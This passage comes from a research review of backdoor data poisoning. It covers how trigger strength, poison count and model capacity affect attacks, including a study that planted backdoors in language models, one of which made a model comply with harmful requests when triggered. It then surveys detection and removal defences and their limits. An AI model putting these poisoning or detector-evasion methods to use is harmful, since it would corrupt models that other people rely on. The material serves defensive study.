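For their image experiments, Seddik and Seddik used handwritten 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST, and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. They measured each pair's averages and spread, then drew 10,000 artificial training points from Gaussian distributions with those values. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. The table shows results with 1 per cent of the source class poisoned, and each success column gives success rates at trigger strengths 1, 3 and 5.

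| Data | Clean accuracy, lazy | Clean accuracy, feature learning | Attack success, lazy | Attack success, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 93% | 93% | 8%, 14%, 33% | 8%, 30%, 70% |
| MNIST | 85% | 97% | 15%, 28%, 59% | 97%, 99%, 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94% | 97% | 7%, 10%, 25% | 95%, 99%, 99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 66% | 71–72% | 33%, 28%, 42% | 53%, 97%, 99% |

Feature learning clearly helps the attacker here. According to the theory, the two versions should have nearly the same clean accuracy, but they do only on the synthetic data. On MNIST they are 12 points apart, so the models differ in something besides the trigger detector, and that difference may account for part of the gap in attack success. On CIFAR-10, the lazy model's 33 per cent attack success at the weakest trigger is about its ordinary error rate, so the backdoor probably didn't work at that strength.

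Seddik and Seddik also trained a neural network in both regimes. With feature learning, a weaker trigger was enough at every fraction of poisoned data they tried, which suggests that the effect is not limited to a single quadratic neuron. They don't describe the network, so the result can't be tied to a particular depth or width.

### When a stronger trigger works less well

Flynn, Yaron Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, found that strengthening a trigger can hurt the attacker, whereas on the budget curve it always helps. They trained a ResNet-18 to tell CIFAR-10 airplanes from cars and poisoned 5 per cent of the training images with a tiny corner patch. As they strengthened the patch in those images, the attack's success rate rose to a peak and then fell.

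They varied the trigger's strength only in the training data and kept it fixed in the test images. This matches an attacker who can edit poisoned images freely but can put only a small sticker on a real sign. Seddik and Seddik strengthen the training and test triggers together.

Flynn and colleagues proved their result for linear classifiers with about as many features as training examples, or at least a comparable number. With squared loss, the weight that such a classifier learns to put on the trigger direction is approximately

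Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C do not depend on α. A weak trigger leaves little trace in the weights. A very strong one makes the poisoned examples so easy to classify that a small weight is enough to fit them, and the weaker trigger at test time then has little effect. The weight peaks at α = √(B/C).

The trigger shifts the score by this weight times the trigger's strength at test time. If the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time, the shift is Aα²/(B + Cα²), which rises steadily with α and levels off. The table follows from these two expressions.

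| Training trigger, relative to the peak strength | Push with a fixed test trigger, share of its maximum | Push with an equally strong test trigger, share of its limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 20% | 99% |

The two papers are therefore consistent. When few examples are poisoned, A and C are both proportional to the poisoned share, so the push in the last column depends only on that share times α², which is Seddik and Seddik's law for the lazy case. In their feature-learning neuron, β shrinks as 1/α² once the trigger is very strong, so a fixed test trigger would eventually lose its effect there too.

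Flynn and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rose as the training trigger got stronger, because poisons that are easy to fit disturb the rest of the classifier less. In their theory, this gain disappears when training examples vastly outnumber features, which may be why it does not show up in a model with unlimited data.

Flynn and colleagues found that triggers work best along directions in which clean data vary least, since little in the clean data opposes a large weight there. Seddik and Seddik say that high-variance directions make the attack easier, but their formula for the budget curve implies the reverse, in agreement with Flynn and colleagues.

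### Directions that clean data never use

In the extreme case, clean data do not vary at all in some direction, as with a pixel that is black in every training image. The classifier's weight on that pixel has no effect on clean inputs, so an attacker can set it freely with poisoned data.

Manoj and Blum generalised this idea in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. They define a model's memorisation capacity as the number of separate sets of irrelevant inputs it could label arbitrarily while still labelling ordinary inputs correctly. They prove that a backdoor is possible if this capacity is at least one for the triggers available to the attacker, and impossible if it is zero. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k backdoors at once.

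The capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If inputs have 784 pixels but clean images occupy only 100 dimensions of that space, a linear classifier has a capacity of at least 684. If the data fill a region that extends in every dimension, any tilt of the boundary mislabels some clean inputs, so a linear classifier through the origin has zero capacity. A more flexible model can still have capacity in that case. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, the true label switches four times over that range, and the model's label can switch ten times. The model can then memorise at least three extra points, because each takes two switches.

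Zero capacity does not guarantee safety in practice. The Gaussian data in Seddik and Seddik's model extends in every direction, so the linear classifier has zero capacity by this definition, yet a strong enough trigger fools it almost every time. The results differ because Manoj and Blum require the model to fit all the training data perfectly and to classify ordinary inputs correctly with probability one, while Seddik and Seddik allow some errors. A strong trigger moves inputs to regions where clean examples are possible but extremely rare.

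When the model has spare capacity, the number of poisoned examples that Manoj and Blum's proof requires does not depend on the number of clean ones, so the poisoned share can shrink towards zero as the training set grows. The number may still be large, because it increases with the model's complexity and the attacker's target success rate.

### One poisoned example

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of poisoned training examples needed to one in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. Earlier proofs for a single poison assumed that the attacker knew all the training data. Their proof assumes the attacker knows only summary facts, including the number of training examples, a limit on their size, the model's design and the training method.

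Like Tyukin and colleagues' stealth attack, the proof relies on the fact that in high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to every clean example. A single poisoned example placed far enough along such a direction has more influence on the model along that direction than all the clean data combined, so training adjusts the model until it gives the poisoned example the attacker's label. At test time, adding a multiple of the poisoned example to any input produces that label.

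An attacker who uses fewer poisoned examples needs to make them stronger. In the general guarantee for linear classifiers, the length of the poison may have to grow roughly in proportion to the number of clean examples. If the attacker knows a direction in which clean data have no component, the required length no longer depends on that number, and the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as one trained only on clean data.

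The paper's revised version also covers ReLU networks, under stricter conditions. The layers must be very wide, the weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the neurons must have no biases. The attacker must also know how sharply the trained network's output can change near the poison. Without biases, multiplying an input by ten multiplies the score by ten, so a large enough trigger can outweigh the rest of the input. Peinemann and colleagues note that their results are most relevant to lazy training in very wide networks, so the results don't establish what one poison does to a network that learns its features.

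In tests on seven datasets, a single poisoned training example made the model give the attacker's label to every triggered test input in the classification tasks. Accuracy on clean inputs fell modestly in some cases. Some triggers were large, however. On CIFAR-10, where the task was to tell vehicles from animals, the poison was no larger than the largest training image, but the trigger added at test time was about four times that size. Adding it to an ordinary picture would probably push many pixels outside their valid range. Peinemann and colleagues deliberately did not study detection, and a check for outliers might well catch such an input.

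### A fixed number of documents in language models

The largest test of whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the training data matters used language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter, so larger models trained on more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish. The backdoor succeeded if the model wrote gibberish after the phrase and normal text otherwise.

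The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though their share of the training tokens fell from 0.0035 per cent for the smallest model to 0.00016 per cent for the largest. Training the two smaller models on half or double the usual amount of text made little difference.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. They continued training a partly trained 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after the trigger. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. In the fine-tuning test, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even as the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The German backdoor faded somewhat during further training on clean text. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoors would survive the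 safety training that follows pretraining.

Seddik and Seddik offer their −1/4 law as a mechanism for the near-constant number of poisons, but it explains only part of the effect. Under the law, if the number of poisons is fixed and there is 20 times more clean data, the trigger must still be about 2.1 times stronger, compared with 4.5 times in the lazy case. Souly and colleagues did not strengthen the trigger for larger models. Their trigger may have been well above the minimum strength at every model size or, as they suggest, the larger models may have learned more from each example. Manoj and Blum's theorem is closer in form to the near-constant result, since its number of poisons does not depend on the amount of clean data. A phrase that never occurs in clean text resembles an unused direction. However, the theorem concerns two-class classifiers that fit their training data perfectly,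 and language models do not fit theirs perfectly.

The figure of 250 is a poor guide to how many images an attacker would need to poison. Souly and colleagues did not test image classifiers, and every poisoned document openly paired the trigger with the unwanted output, which clean-label poisons never do. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors".

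A constant poison count is least likely to carry over to a classifier when the trigger is membership of a class. Every correctly labelled stop sign in the training set then counteracts the poisons, so adding clean data dilutes them. Setting α to zero in Seddik and Seddik's formula gives a simple version of this case, in which the poisons are ordinary source-class examples with false labels. In the 93 per cent example, mislabelling 1 per cent of the source class raises its error rate only from 6.7 to about 7.0 per cent.

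## Detecting and removing a planted behaviour

A poisoned picture may look ordinary, but if a network has learned to give it the attacker's label, the network's features must encode whatever leads to that label. A defender with the training data can therefore search those features for examples that do not fit their label. The usual filters are based on different assumptions about where the poisoned examples lie in feature space.

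### Poisons that stretch a class

Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on 500 stop signs and adds them to 5,000 real speed-limit signs under the label "speed limit". The images with that label now form two groups, and if the groups lie far apart in feature space, the class stretches along the line between them. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, turned this into a filter:

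1. Train a network on the suspect data and compute the features h(x) of every training image.
2. For each label, subtract the average feature vector and find the direction v along which the features vary most.
3. Score each image by ((h(x) − average) · v)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisons expected, and retrain from scratch.

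If poisons make up a share ε of the class and the averages of the two groups are a distance D apart, the split adds ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance along the line between them. With 10 per cent poisons and a D of 8 standard deviations, it adds about 5.8 times the clean variance, so v lies close to that line and the poisons get the highest scores. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if D² is at least 6σ²/ε, where σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The required distance grows as poisons become rarer, from 7.7σ when they make up 10 per cent of the class to 24.5σ when they make up 1 per cent. Smaller distances may be enough in practice, because Tran and colleagues did not try to optimise the constant 6.

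The CIFAR-10 experiments added 250 or 500 marked images to a class of 5,000. In the weakest attack listed, the network assigned 74.2 per cent of marked test images to the target class. The filter missed 57 of the 250 poisons, but after retraining that rate fell to 2.0 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent for a network trained on clean data. When a backdoor worked on more than 98 per cent of marked images, the filter nearly always removed every poison, because the strong feature that makes a backdoor reliable also makes its poisons easier to detect. The same calculation on raw pixels failed because ordinary variation between pictures obscures a small mark.

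Tran and colleagues called the signature a property of all known backdoor attacks, but the hidden-trigger attack soon proved an exception. Saha and colleagues tested the filter under conditions that favoured the defender, who knew the affected class and could flag 135 images to find 100 poisons. The filter found none of the poisons for most pairs of classes, and almost half in the best case. The poisons were barely separated from the real images of the target class, so the filter had little stretch to measure.

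### Two clusters under one label

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) similarly observe that a backdoored network identifies a real speed-limit sign by its own features, but labels a marked stop sign as a speed-limit sign because it detects the features of a stop sign together with those of the mark. The defender records the last hidden layer's activations for all training images, groups them by label and reduces each group to about ten dimensions. The defender then splits each group into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each point to the nearer of two centres.

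K-means produces two clusters even when a class is clean, so the defender needs a further test. The defender can compare the clusters' sizes. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 30 to 70, while a poisoned class splits roughly according to the share of poisons. This comparison assumes that poisons are a minority. The defender can also use the silhouette score, which measures how well the two clusters separate. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned classes and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so no threshold would have sorted them perfectly.

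Chen and colleagues preferred a third test, exclusionary reclassification. The defender retrains the network without the suspect cluster and then uses it to classify the removed images. Clean images mostly get the same label as before. On handwritten digits, the retrained network assigned between 90 and 98 per cent of the removed poisoned images to their source class, so the test also reveals which class the attacker took them from.

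The clusters separated poisons from clean images with 99.97 per cent accuracy on digits, compared with 58.6 per cent for clusters of raw pixels. The separation was perfect on traffic signs, where the poisons were stop signs with a mark like a Post-it note. Knowing the source class also means that repair needs less training. In one test on digits, Chen and colleagues gave the poisons their correct labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 passes over the relabelled images, whereas retraining from scratch took 80 passes over the full data. The error rate on a mixture of clean and marked images fell from 31–35 per cent to at most 1.6 per cent.

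Clustering is less certain to work if the stop signs have no mark. Chen and colleagues think their method succeeds because a backdoored network must still distinguish ordinary stop signs from speed-limit signs, which also keeps the marked stop signs apart from the speed-limit signs. When they gave the digits 7, 8 and 9 a single label, those digits separated much less, probably because the network never had to learn the difference. If enough unmarked stop signs had false labels, they might blend into the speed-limit class in the same way.

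Other results limit what a defender can conclude from clusters. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that clean and poisoned features separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10. However, Tran and colleagues removed most of the poisons in attacks that included single-pixel triggers, so the outcome probably depends on the details of the attack and the filter. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) examined triggers that work on unpoisoned models. Silhouette scores could not distinguish sets containing these triggered images from clean sets, and many clean sets scored higher.

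### Neighbours with a different label

Feature collision produces the opposite mismatch, since a poison's label fits the picture but not the features. In *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) compare each training image with its k nearest neighbours in feature space and drop it if its label differs from the most common label among them.

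The number k should be more than twice the number of poisons, so that they cannot outvote the clean images around them. A defender does not know how many poisons there are, but Peri and colleagues found that a k of one to two times the size of the largest class worked well. With a much larger k, the neighbourhood includes images from other classes and the filter discards too many clean images.

They tested the filter on sets of poisons that had succeeded without a defence. For comparison, they also tried removing the images furthest from their class average.

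| Attack | Filter | Poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% |
| Feature collision | Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% |
| Convex polytope | Nearest neighbours | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Convex polytope | Distance from class average | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |

No attack succeeded against the nearest-neighbour filter. Adversarial training stopped 98.6 per cent of the polytope attacks, but the networks' accuracy on clean images was 85.2 per cent, compared with 93.9 per cent with the filter.

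These conditions are favourable because the features came from networks that Peri and colleagues had first trained on clean data. The filter also needs enough correctly labelled images of the source class near each poison. It became less reliable when that class had fewer than 70 per cent as many images as the others, although duplicating the class's images fixed this. Peri and colleagues warn that the filter may fail if poisons do not cluster near the attacked input. MetaPoison's poisons did not cluster there before retraining, so the filter would probably miss many of them.

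### Reconstructing the trigger

Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no training data to filter. Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method, reconstructs possible triggers from the model itself. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) explains that the defender computes, for each class, a small change that makes the model assign other images to that class. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, the defender treats the model as backdoored. The method works well against patches but can miss triggers that cover the whole image, such as a blended picture or a slight warp.

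A search for one small change that makes the model misclassify images of every class will not find one when the trigger is membership of a class. The model already misreads unaltered stop signs, so these need no change, but a yield sign needs as large a change as it did before the behaviour was planted. At best, the search could find a change that makes other images look like stop signs, and that change would not be small.

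A class-by-class test would find this fault, and the simplest is a confusion matrix from a test set that includes every class the model should know. A defender with access to the training data can also use exclusionary reclassification if the false labels form a separate cluster. If the triggering class lies outside the model's task, the defender needs something like Berta and colleagues' comparison with reference models. When a face matcher has merged classes, the error appears only when someone compares photographs of the merged pair, so testing individuals separately is not enough.

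### Inspecting what the network responds to

Defenders can also synthesise images from the network and ask people what the images show. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues planted 12 triggers in an ImageNet classifier, including patches, image styles and natural objects. With the best tool, people chose the right trigger from eight options about half the time, compared with 12.5 per cent by guessing. The method is useful for generating hypotheses, but it would miss many backdoors.

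A defender can compare a synthetic picture with the real photographs that most activate the same neuron. This helps against Gradient Slingshots, which changes the synthetic picture much more than it changes which photographs rank highest. In two of Bareeva and colleagues' tests, the overlap between the top photographs before and after the attack was 0.84 and 0.56, where 1 would mean identical sets, so many of the original photographs remained in both. The check is not conclusive, because Nanfack and colleagues showed that fine-tuning can change the top photographs too.

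### Traces in inputs, features and weights

All these methods examine one kind of evidence at a time. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, October 2026) compared the traces that backdoors leave in three places. It tested ten attacks on four image datasets, mainly with ResNet-18, with VGG16 and a small vision transformer as further checks.

They measured an attack's trace in the input by how much the trigger changed an image's pixels and appearance, and its trace in the features by how far triggered images separated from clean ones in the layer before the output. For the parameters, they measured whether particular channels responded unusually strongly to the trigger or had an unusually large influence on later layers. They ranked the results within each dataset from 0 (the smallest trace) to 100. The table averages the two attacks in each family.

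| Attack family | Input | Features | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or blended picture | 50 | 65 | 57 |
| Barely visible warp or colour change | 23 | 62 | 70 |
| Designed to reduce separation in features | 63 | 29 | 46 |
| Correctly labelled poisons | 66 | 35 | 29 |
| Style filter or direct edit of the model | 57 | 94 | 72 |

No single attack or family of attacks left the smallest trace in all three places. Even the most balanced attack scored 42 in the place where it was most visible. Within datasets, measures of the input and measures of the parameters had an average rank correlation of −0.28, so attacks that changed the image less tended, if anything, to leave larger traces in the weights.

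Some attacks appeared to leave little trace because the backdoor barely worked. Tajalli and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking without attacks that succeeded less than 60 or 80 per cent of the time, and the main result did not change. At the 80 per cent limit, however, the smallest traces in features and in parameters each came from a single remaining configuration. The comparison across all three places also relies largely on ResNet-18, because the parameter measures do not apply to the transformer and cover only three attacks on VGG16.

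Only one of these measures needs just the model's weights. The others require clean data and either the trigger or the poisoned training examples, so they are tools for researchers who already know the attack. When Tajalli and colleagues compared the traces with the results of ten defences, each defence tended to do best against attacks that left the kind of trace it was built to exploit. A defender who does not know the attack therefore has reason to use several kinds of test. Every attack in the study adds something to the image or transforms it, so the results may not apply to a trigger that is a natural class.

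### Suppressing a trigger without removing the backdoor

Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data does not always remove the backdoor. In Li and colleagues' tests of CLIP, it nearly removed the backdoor on one dataset but left it largely working on another. Clean data do not contain the trigger, so they have no examples that directly contradict the planted rule.

Unlearning provides that contradiction by training the model on correctly labelled images that contain the trigger, which the defender must know or have reconstructed. When the trigger is unknown, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022) uses correctly labelled adversarial examples instead, as Niu and colleagues did later. The 2022 method can also start from poisoned training data. The defender partly repairs the model with a random sample of that data, uses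 the repaired model to select cleaner images, and repeats the process.

Pruning removes parts of the network instead. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which the defender deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean data until accuracy falls to a set limit, then fine-tunes what remains. This version needs trusted data and loses some accuracy. It suits backdoors like the one Gu and colleagues planted in a traffic-sign classifier, where some neurons fired only when the trigger was present. Another version needs no data, because the defender uses the weights to estimate how strongly each channel can amplify its input, then removes the most sensitive channels. Tajalli and colleagues note that it still stops many attacks with faint triggers or well-hidden features. Neither version seems well suited to a class trigger, because the neurons that respond to stop signs also respond during ordinary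 use.

Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works. In March 2026, *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* tested whether other changes to an image could still produce the target class. The paper argues that a backdoor creates a region of feature space, and that the original trigger is only one way to reach it. In one backdoored model, shifting the features of clean images in the direction associated with the trigger raised the average probability of the target class from about 7 to about 90 per cent before the shift was two-thirds complete.

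The next table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. BAN fine-tunes the model while disturbing its neurons in the most damaging way. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the model to imitate the inner layers of a clean model.

| Original trigger | Before repair | Original, after BAN | Others, after BAN | Original, after NAD | Others, after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 97.3% | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
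| Blended picture | 84.0% | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Warp | 60.3% | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Varies with the image | 88.3% | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Both repairs cut the original trigger's success rate to about chance level, roughly 10 per cent, except in one case where it was 21.1 per cent. Alternative triggers still succeeded 63 to 87 per cent of the time. Unlearning the original trigger gave a similar result. When the defender unlearned an alternative trigger, alternative triggers still worked more than 95 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 for three of the four backdoors.

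A low success rate for the known trigger is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. It is harder to tell whether the remaining vulnerability is the old backdoor. Targeted adversarial examples also fool networks that nobody has tampered with, so ordinary fragility may account for part of the 63 to 87 per cent. The paper does not report running the same search on a clean model, which would show how large that part is.

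When the trigger is a class, such as stop signs, a defender does not have to guess what to unlearn. Fine-tuning on data that include correctly labelled stop signs ought therefore to help more than fine-tuning does against a secret patch, but none of these repair experiments tested that case.

### What no detector can guarantee

Every detector described here relies on an assumption about how a backdoor differs from ordinary data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023), Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue that detectors need such an assumption, because without one a backdoor is indistinguishable from a natural feature. If every training image with a yellow square has the label "speed limit", nobody can tell from the images alone whether an attacker added the squares or the real signs have them. They base their own detector on the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the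 training data.

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect from the finished model's answers. They also proved that, for certain networks with a single hidden layer of random weights, access to the weights does not make the backdoor detectable.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) covers deeper networks. They assume that the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and that inputs are whole numbers within a limited range. If the first layer compresses strongly enough, even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish tampered models from honest ones. The backdoor lets its owner pair any input with a different one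 that produces almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody else can do this efficiently. Honest models of this kind contain such pairs too, so the attacker's advantage is knowing how to find them.

Choudhary and colleagues extend undetectability to pretrained image classifiers. They assume that sparse PCA detection, a statistical problem, is computationally hard and that the classifier's decisions have enough margin to survive a little noise. Under those conditions, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a copy of the original with random noise added to its weights. The theorem does not cover a defender who has the original weights and can check for changes, because it compares the backdoored model only with the noisy copy.

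The theorems about triggers concern a secret that the attacker holds. A model that classifies stop signs as speed-limit signs involves no such secret, and anyone who tests it on a few stop signs can see the fault, regardless of its weights. Undetectability also does not rule out repair, since a defender can retrain a suspect model without first proving that it contains a backdoor.
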